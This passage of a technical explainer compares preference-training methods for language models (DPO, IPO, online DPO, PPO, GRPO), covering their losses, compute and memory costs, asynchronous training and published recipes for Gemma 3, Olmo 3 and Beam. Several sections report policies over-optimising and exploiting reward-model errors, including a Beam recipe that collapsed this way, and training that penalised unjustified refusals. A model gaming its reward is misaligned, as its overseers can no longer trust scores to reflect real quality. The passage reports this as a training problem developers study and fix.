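One round can't move the policy far. Even perfect imitation of the best of four responses gives a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats, so larger changes take several rounds of generation and training. This makes the method slow but fairly safe with a weak reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model and the sampling as well as the critic. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, π* = π_ref·exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy is optimal:

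r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋:

−log σ(β·log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β·log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)))

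where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that the score is now β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. Researchers call that score the implicit reward.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The gap becomes 0.1 × 1.39, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.626. To predict the labeller's choice with 73% confidence, the policy has to multiply the odds between the responses by exp(10), or about 22,000. If both responses are 100 tokens long, this takes an average shift of only 0.05 nats per token in each.

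DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning on pairs of responses, so it is simple to run. Because the data are fixed, developers can calculate the reference policy's probabilities once in advance and then keep only the policy in memory. However, the policy trains only on responses that it or another model wrote before training began, so nobody checks what it starts to write during training. DPO also cannot train on prompts without labelled responses, whereas PPO can.

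Several other variants of DPO also change the loss. KTO learns from single ratings such as a thumbs-up, so it could use the product feedback described in the previous section. SimPO drops the reference policy, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and sets a minimum gap between the two responses' scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, recommends SimPO as the default for most developers. However, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) cited comparisons in which DPO and its variants performed about the same.

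### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell.

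With a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, but these fits don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

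The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF, where the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. DPO's loss contains only the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly constrain the probabilities of other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, and the only labels are one person preferring y₁ to y₂ and another preferring y₂ to y₁. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, even if it almost always writes y₃, a response nobody has judged. PPO would sample y₃ and apply a KL penalty to it, but DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training.

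Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small artificial task with one labelled pair, where all three methods moved a lot of probability to unseen sequences while the probability of both labelled ones fell. A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a bad sign. If the reference model was trained on the chosen responses, almost any movement away from it lowers their probability on average, and in the summarisation runs the win rate at first improved as that probability fell.

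IPO led to less over-optimisation than DPO, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. If labellers always prefer the same response in a pair, DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two responses becomes, so β restrains the model less and less. IPO instead sets a target gap and penalises the squared distance from it.

Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on labelled pairs, the warning signs that are easiest to check, predicted which checkpoint wrote the best summaries. A length penalty did not prevent the decline. A developer using DPO therefore has to save several checkpoints and have a person or a trusted model compare their outputs, which uses up some of the money DPO saved.

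### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps the loss but brings back fresh responses:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model, a language model or a person picks the better one.
3. The program takes one DPO step on that pair and returns to step 1.

If the policy drifts towards an unseen response like y₃, that response soon appears in a pair and can lose the comparison, depending on the judge. In the earlier three-response example, a person would mark down the bad response C, but the reward model that overrates C would keep scoring it higher. Online DPO with a fixed reward model is therefore open to the same exploitation as PPO, and online DPO with human judges continually needs new labels.

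DPO's update is very close to that of RLOO with two samples. Both raise the probability of the better response and lower that of the worse one. RLOO scales the step by the difference in reward, while DPO scales it by how far the policy still is from predicting the choice and ignores how much better the preferred response was. This discards information when the scores are accurate, but it also keeps one extremely high score from dominating an update.

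Online DPO has no critic to train, but unlike ordinary DPO, it needs a judge and has to generate responses during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three models for online DPO and two for ordinary DPO. Its compute ratings, which are not measurements, place online DPO between ordinary DPO and GRPO.

### How much the choice of algorithm matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues examined how much the choice of algorithm matters. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, separately with DPO and with PPO, using the same comparisons from five datasets of at most 60,908 pairs each. They then tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks.

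PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain.

The choice of data mattered far more. Training with DPO on each of fourteen datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, and three of the datasets left the model below its starting score of 56.8. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated separate qualities of each response and the ratings were averaged into one score.

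A better reward model improved PPO less than its gains in best-of-16 selection might suggest. Picking the best of 16 responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion-parameter one raised the score on long-form tasks from 56.9 to 61.1. In PPO training, the same change raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. With the large reward model and prompts from the mathematics test's own training set, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. DPO could have used those prompts only if someone had first collected and labelled responses to them.

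These results are also from 2024 and cover one family of models. Ivison and colleagues compared the methods using the same labels but not the same compute, and they report that PPO used considerably more.

### A comparison with equal search budgets

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google came closer to matching compute in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (EMNLP industry track, 2025). They gave each algorithm a fixed budget and, in most cases, tried three values for each of three settings. This took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The policy and the reward model each had 2 billion parameters. The table shows how often some of the policies beat the supervised model, according to a 7-billion-parameter judge.

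| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| Imitating the best of n | 68% | 58% |
| Online IPO or similar (IPO) | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues say that their DPO collects new preferences during training, but they do not explicitly say the same of IPO. Each figure is based on 200 prompts, so a difference between two methods has to be about 9 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. GRPO's lead over PPO on summaries is that large, but its lead over online DPO is not. They name IPO and best-of-n imitation among the consistently strong methods, but neither did better than PPO in dialogue.

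PPO may again have been poorly tuned, because the search covered the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not the settings for the clip or the critic. The judge was right only about 70% of the time and came from the same Gemma family as the reward model, so the two may share some biases. Some runs with high rewards had collapsed into repeating a fragment of a word. Still, the result agrees with *Back to Basics*, and it comes from newer models and a much wider search. At this model size, removing the critic doesn't seem to hurt performance. The result doesn't show how much fresh responses help, because the DPO tested was online.

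### Generating and learning in parallel

Methods that sample during training spend much of their time waiting. In the usual synchronous setup, the policy generates a batch of answers, and the next batch starts only after the program has updated the weights. Lambert points out that one very long answer can delay the rest of the batch.

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of machines to generate responses while another trains the model on responses that are already finished. If generation takes 60 seconds per batch and training takes 40, each step takes 100 seconds when they alternate and 60 when they run in parallel, a saving of 40%. Overlapping them can save at most half the time, when both take equally long.

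The drawback is that the responses are stale, meaning they come from an older policy. The importance weights described earlier can correct for this, but a few of them may become very large. If four responses have weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the update is about as reliable as one based on 1.6 equally weighted responses. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a fall in this number, called the effective sample size, reliably predicts noisier updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and they report stable training with responses up to 128 updates old.

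Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness plain GRPO tolerates. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on verifiable rewards, and copied the learner's weights to the generating policy once every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. For example, if a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is just stable at S = 4, the limit at S = 16 is about 1 × 10⁻⁶. Each update then moves the policy about a quarter as far, which can easily cancel the time saved by waiting less.

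In runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. A run that fails at update 800 would fail at about 1,600 with the rate halved, and a developer who stops the second run at 1,000 would think the problem had gone away. Song and colleagues therefore advise testing a chosen pair of settings over the full length of the planned run.

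Sampling responses in groups makes staleness worse. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO can't use any response until the whole group is finished, so the early ones become stale while waiting for the slowest. The critic that GRPO removed would have avoided this wait because it can evaluate each response separately. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) instead overlaps generation and training while ensuring that every response still comes from the current policy. It reports much higher throughput with comparable results.

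### Whether fresh samples are worth the price

The main argument for a fixed dataset is that it leaves money for other things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as with DPO. At the upper figure, one PPO run costs as much as running DPO on eight different datasets. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the choice of dataset changed the average score by up to 9.5 points, while switching to PPO changed it by 0.7. Fresh samples also give a policy more chances to exploit a fixed reward model's errors.

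However, a fixed dataset can't show what the policy has started to get wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest that these errors begin early. Ivison and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which DPO did poorly when the comparisons were unlike the model's own outputs, while PPO and a partly online DPO did better. PPO's average lead over DPO is 0.7 points, but its lead on code is 2.9 points, and a developer with a good reward model and plenty of unlabelled prompts may gain more.

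Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by 1.2 points on both the best of their five datasets, UltraFeedback, and the worst. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites their work when it suggests that good, diverse data let DPO catch up, but these figures don't show that. The review also argues more generally that sampling matters most where the comparisons cover too little. This is plausible but needs a test that varies coverage and holds everything else fixed.

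Samples may not have to come from the model's latest weights. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method that reuses older samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples. That weakens the case for making machines wait for each weight update. It is a poor argument for offline DPO, because the reused samples still came from the model during its own training, and a check on the answer had scored them. With a learned reward model, old samples also have old scores, which may contain errors that newer comparisons would have corrected.

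## What combinations of variants cost

Developers usually combine several variants, and their compute and memory requirements interact. For example, dropping the critic frees enough memory to hold an ensemble of reward models, but if the ensemble works best with a small KL penalty, training still needs the reference policy. Counting operations and memory gives a common basis for comparing combinations, but measured training times change which savings matter most.

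### Counting operations and memory

The count below extends the earlier estimate of PPO's compute per response to other combinations. It is arithmetic for an idealised run, not a measurement, and assumes that all four networks have N parameters and that PPO makes one update per batch. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, because the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and a training update takes three times as many. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for faster RLHF training, divides a round of PPO into six jobs:

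| Job | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the response | 2N |
| The reward model scores it | 2N |
| The critic predicts the reward | 2N |
| The reference policy supplies its probabilities | 2N |
| The policy trains | 6N |
| The critic trains | 6N |
| Total | 20N |

The earlier memory estimates were 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one. The second figure matches the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which lists 54 GB for the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. With four 7-billion-parameter networks, the policy and critic are trained and need 112 GB each, while the two frozen networks need 14 GB each, for a total of 252 GB.

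| Combination | Operations per token | Memory, 7B networks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward model | 20N | 252 GB |
| PPO without the reference policy | 18N | 238 GB |
| PPO with five reward models | 28N | 308 GB |
| PPO with one reward model a tenth of the policy's size | 18.2N | 239 GB |
| PPO with five reward models of that size | 19.0N | 245 GB |
| No critic | 12N | 140 GB |
| No critic, five reward models | 20N | 196 GB |
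| No critic or reference policy | 10N | 126 GB |
| No critic or reference policy, and an answer check instead of a reward model | 8N | 112 GB |

Dropping the critic saves as many operations as four more full-size reward models use, and twice as much memory. A developer who drops the critic and adds four reward models therefore uses 20N operations, the same as PPO, and 56 GB less memory.

The sizes of the networks matter as much as their number. InstructGPT trained its largest policy with a much smaller critic and reward model, so by this count that run needed only 10.3N operations per token, where N is the policy's size. Dropping the critic would have saved less than 3% of them. In most of Coste and colleagues' experiments, each reward model was about 3% of the policy's size. With a KL penalty and a critic as large as the policy, their five-member ensemble would need about 18.3N operations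 per token, compared with 18.1N for a single reward model. If each reward model were as large as the policy, using five instead of one would add 40%.

Extra networks add computation to each round, and running more rounds multiplies the total. Compared with one round of PPO using one reward model, four full rounds take 4 times as many operations with one reward model and 5.6 times as many with five full-size reward models.

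Dropping the KL penalty saves the reference policy's 2N only if nothing else in training needs that network. The regret-based method of Wang and colleagues, for example, has no explicit penalty but still measures KL divergence.

The count leaves out a good deal:

- Generation is much slower per operation than the other jobs.
- Activations, the intermediate results that a network holds while it works, also take memory. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the stored results for a text of 32,768 tokens add 18.7 GB to the 54 GB of weights.
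- Methods without a critic need several responses per prompt. With a fixed set of prompts, four responses each at 12N take 2.4 times as many operations as one response each at 20N.
- PPO often trains on each batch more than once. Four passes raise the total from 20N to 56N, and dropping the critic then saves 46% instead of 40%.
- A reward model that writes out its reasoning needs more than 2N. If it reads the response and an equally long one for comparison, then writes a verdict of the same length, it needs 6N, and the writing is slow.
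- Failed runs, the search for good settings, and labels don't appear at all.

### Where the time goes

Generation accounts for 2N of PPO's 20N operations, or 10%, but takes most of the time. In *OpenRLHF* (2024), it took 80% of training time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on A100 GPUs. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports a share of more than 68.4%. Generating each token requires reading all the policy's weights from memory, while scoring and training process many tokens each time the weights are read. *OPPO* (2025) reports that utilisation stayed below 40% during generation on three kinds of GPU.

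The table converts the operation counts into time. It assumes that the jobs run one after another, that generation takes the measured share of the time, and that the remaining time is split among the other five jobs in proportion to their operation counts.

| Change to PPO | Operations | Time, if generation takes 80% | Time, if generation takes 68.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the reference policy | −10% | −2% | −4% |
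| Drop the critic | −40% | −9% | −14% |
| Add four full-size reward models | +40% | +9% | +14% |

In percentage terms, an ensemble adds much less time than operations, and dropping the critic saves less time than operations. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that RLOO needs more sampling to get its better baseline. A method without a critic could generate 67% more responses than PPO before it used as many operations, but only 10% to 16% more before it took as much time.

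This probably understates the benefit of dropping the critic. OpenRLHF's tests also showed that larger batches make generation much faster, but that systems which keep all the networks on the same GPUs run short of memory for larger batches. Using the critic's 112 GB for this purpose could therefore speed up generation, the slowest job.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives less favourable figures for ensembles. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it lists 30 to 45 seconds of generation in a PPO step of 50 to 75 seconds, which agrees with the other sources. But it also lists 5 to 8 seconds for scoring, so running four more reward models in sequence would lengthen the step by about 40%. These round figures may be illustrative, since they allow only 8 to 12 seconds for four training passes, which by the count take at least 12 times as many operations as scoring. Developers can also run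 the reward models in parallel, which requires more machines.

Reasoning models spend an even larger share of their time on generation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives GPU-hours for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final reinforcement-learning runs used 79,537 GPU-hours to generate responses and 35,605 to train on them. The training machines were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for responses. If that share applies to all 35,605 hours, about 8% of the total GPU-hours went into updating the policy.

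With no critic or reference policy, and with a simple check to compute the reward, training would instead account for 75% of the counted operations. Slow generation explains much of the gap. Olmo 3's training also discarded every group in which all responses received the same reward, so the policy generated many responses that it never trained on.

A much larger system divided its GPUs in similar proportions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any token. Its reinforcement-learning system used up to 8,576 GPUs to generate responses and 1,920 for training, so 82% were used for generation. Many of the tasks involved software tools, and a typical attempt took 12 minutes. About one update in five included at least one attempt that had taken more than six hours.

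Reflection avoided waiting for those attempts by running generation and training in parallel. On average, the tokens came from a policy five versions old, and the company reports stable training. In *OPPO*'s tests, a staleness of five slowed learning and lowered the final quality. The two systems define and handle staleness differently, so neither result shows whether a staleness of five is safe in general.

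### The runs before the final run

Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 took about 1.41 million GPU-hours. Developers spent 92% of them on development, testing data, reward functions and settings, and the rest on the final runs.

A change that saves time in every run therefore saves far more in total than it does in the final run, but that saving can be lost if the change makes training harder to tune. If Olmo 3's total is equivalent to about 12 full-length runs, saving 9% on each adds up to little more than one run. A variant that saves 9% per run but needs two more attempts to find good settings would increase the total.

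Reflection tried to predict the results of its runs before starting them. Its method estimates how common a behaviour is in the supervised model's responses and how much extra reward it earns within a group. The behaviour should spread or fade depending on whether it earns more or less than the alternatives. The method needs a few dozen scored groups and one constant, which the researchers fitted on a single completed run.

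Across 318 post-training runs, the predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best reward among several samples. Such a forecast could help developers avoid some unpromising runs, but people still have to judge whether the reward measures the right thing.

The costs of compute and labels can be compared in dollars. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, Olmo 3's final reinforcement-learning runs cost about $230,000 and its development about $2.6 million. At the 2023 price given earlier, 100,000 human comparisons would cost $67,000. Labels would therefore be a small part of the total for a project like this, but they could easily be the largest expense for a team that fine-tunes a small model a few times.

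### What published recipes combine

By October 2026, GRPO and its variants were a standard part of post-training, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Developers combine them with answer checks, language-model judges or preference reward models. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks.

Three recipes from 2025 and 2026 show how developers combine these parts.

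| | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Olmo 3 Think (December 2025) | Beam (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward source | Reward models trained on human feedback; code execution; correct answers in mathematics | Answer checks and a language-model judge | Answer checks; judges with written criteria; a generative reward model calibrated on human labels |
| KL treatment | A moving reference (WARP); strength undisclosed | No KL term in the reinforcement-learning loss | Training minimises KL divergence from two teacher models when merging them |
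| Rounds | Undisclosed | One DPO stage, then reinforcement learning | New human labels every two weeks; three versions of the conversation recipe |
| Optimiser | BOND and WARP | DPO, then a modified GRPO | A relative of GRPO, then distillation |
| Averaging of reward models | Averaged weights (WARM); number of models undisclosed | A check or a judge, depending on the task | One generative reward model for conversation, with penalties from two graders |

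#### Gemma 3

Google's Gemma 3 is one of the few released models whose published recipe includes reward-model averaging. Its other main technique is BOND, which trains the policy to imitate the responses that best-of-n sampling would select. Google doesn't disclose the number of reward models, the strength of the KL penalty or the number of rounds, so the recipe can't be placed in the tables above.

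The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 1338 in preliminary results on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, and its predecessor scored 1220. With that difference, the new model would win about 66% of comparisons between the two. Besides reward-model averaging (WARM), it had a different architecture, a better teacher for distillation and new rewards for mathematics and code. The published ablations, which test one change at a time, cover architecture and vision but not WARM, so the higher score isn't evidence that WARM in particular helped.

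#### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute changed its method within a year. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 was trained on verifiable rewards using PPO with a KL penalty. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers switched to GRPO and no longer needed a reward model, presumably because they had used it to initialize the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Olmo 3 then dropped the KL term. If the critic was the size of the policy, switching to GRPO and dropping the KL term would together cut the count from 18N to 8N.

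*Olmo 3* (2025) gets its comparisons without using people or a judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, it pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and treats the larger model's response as preferred. Training the policy to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it on many tests.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show what each stage added:

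| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |

DPO produced nearly all of the gain in programming and most of the gain in conversation, while reinforcement learning produced the gain in following instructions. The stages ran in a fixed order, so the table can't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without DPO. The developers later extended reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps. They stopped for lack of compute while performance was still improving, so compute limits partly determined the published recipe.

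#### Beam

Beam's conversation training is closest to the original form of RLHF. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new judgments of the latest model's responses to 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. These batches are much smaller than InstructGPT's because they calibrate a language model that can already judge responses, rather than train a reward model from scratch.

The new labels also showed that people's priorities changed as the model improved. When the model was weak, coverage of the question had the most influence on their overall preference, but they later gave more weight to whether the answer stayed focused. A reward model calibrated only on the early judgments would have kept rewarding coverage.

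Reflection also reduced the compute needed for judging by running each comparison in only one order, whereas Lee and colleagues ran both. Its reward model compares each response with a fixed response from another model, always in the same order for a given prompt. Any bonus for coming first is then roughly the same for every response in the group, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average.

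The first version of this recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second stopped improving early. The third kept improving to the end of training, and human raters preferred the resulting model to GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.3% of comparisons. Reflection's automated judge had predicted 56.5%, which suggests the gain was real and didn't come from exploiting errors again.

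Between versions, Reflection introduced stronger judges and better comparison responses, then fixed the faults the policy had exploited. It also penalised long answers, unnecessary follow-up questions and unjustified refusals. Changes to the supervised training data had separately raised the starting model's expected win rate against GLM-5.2 from about 24% to 37%. The final result therefore supports the whole combination, but it doesn't show how much the fortnightly labels, the stronger judges or GRPO contributed.
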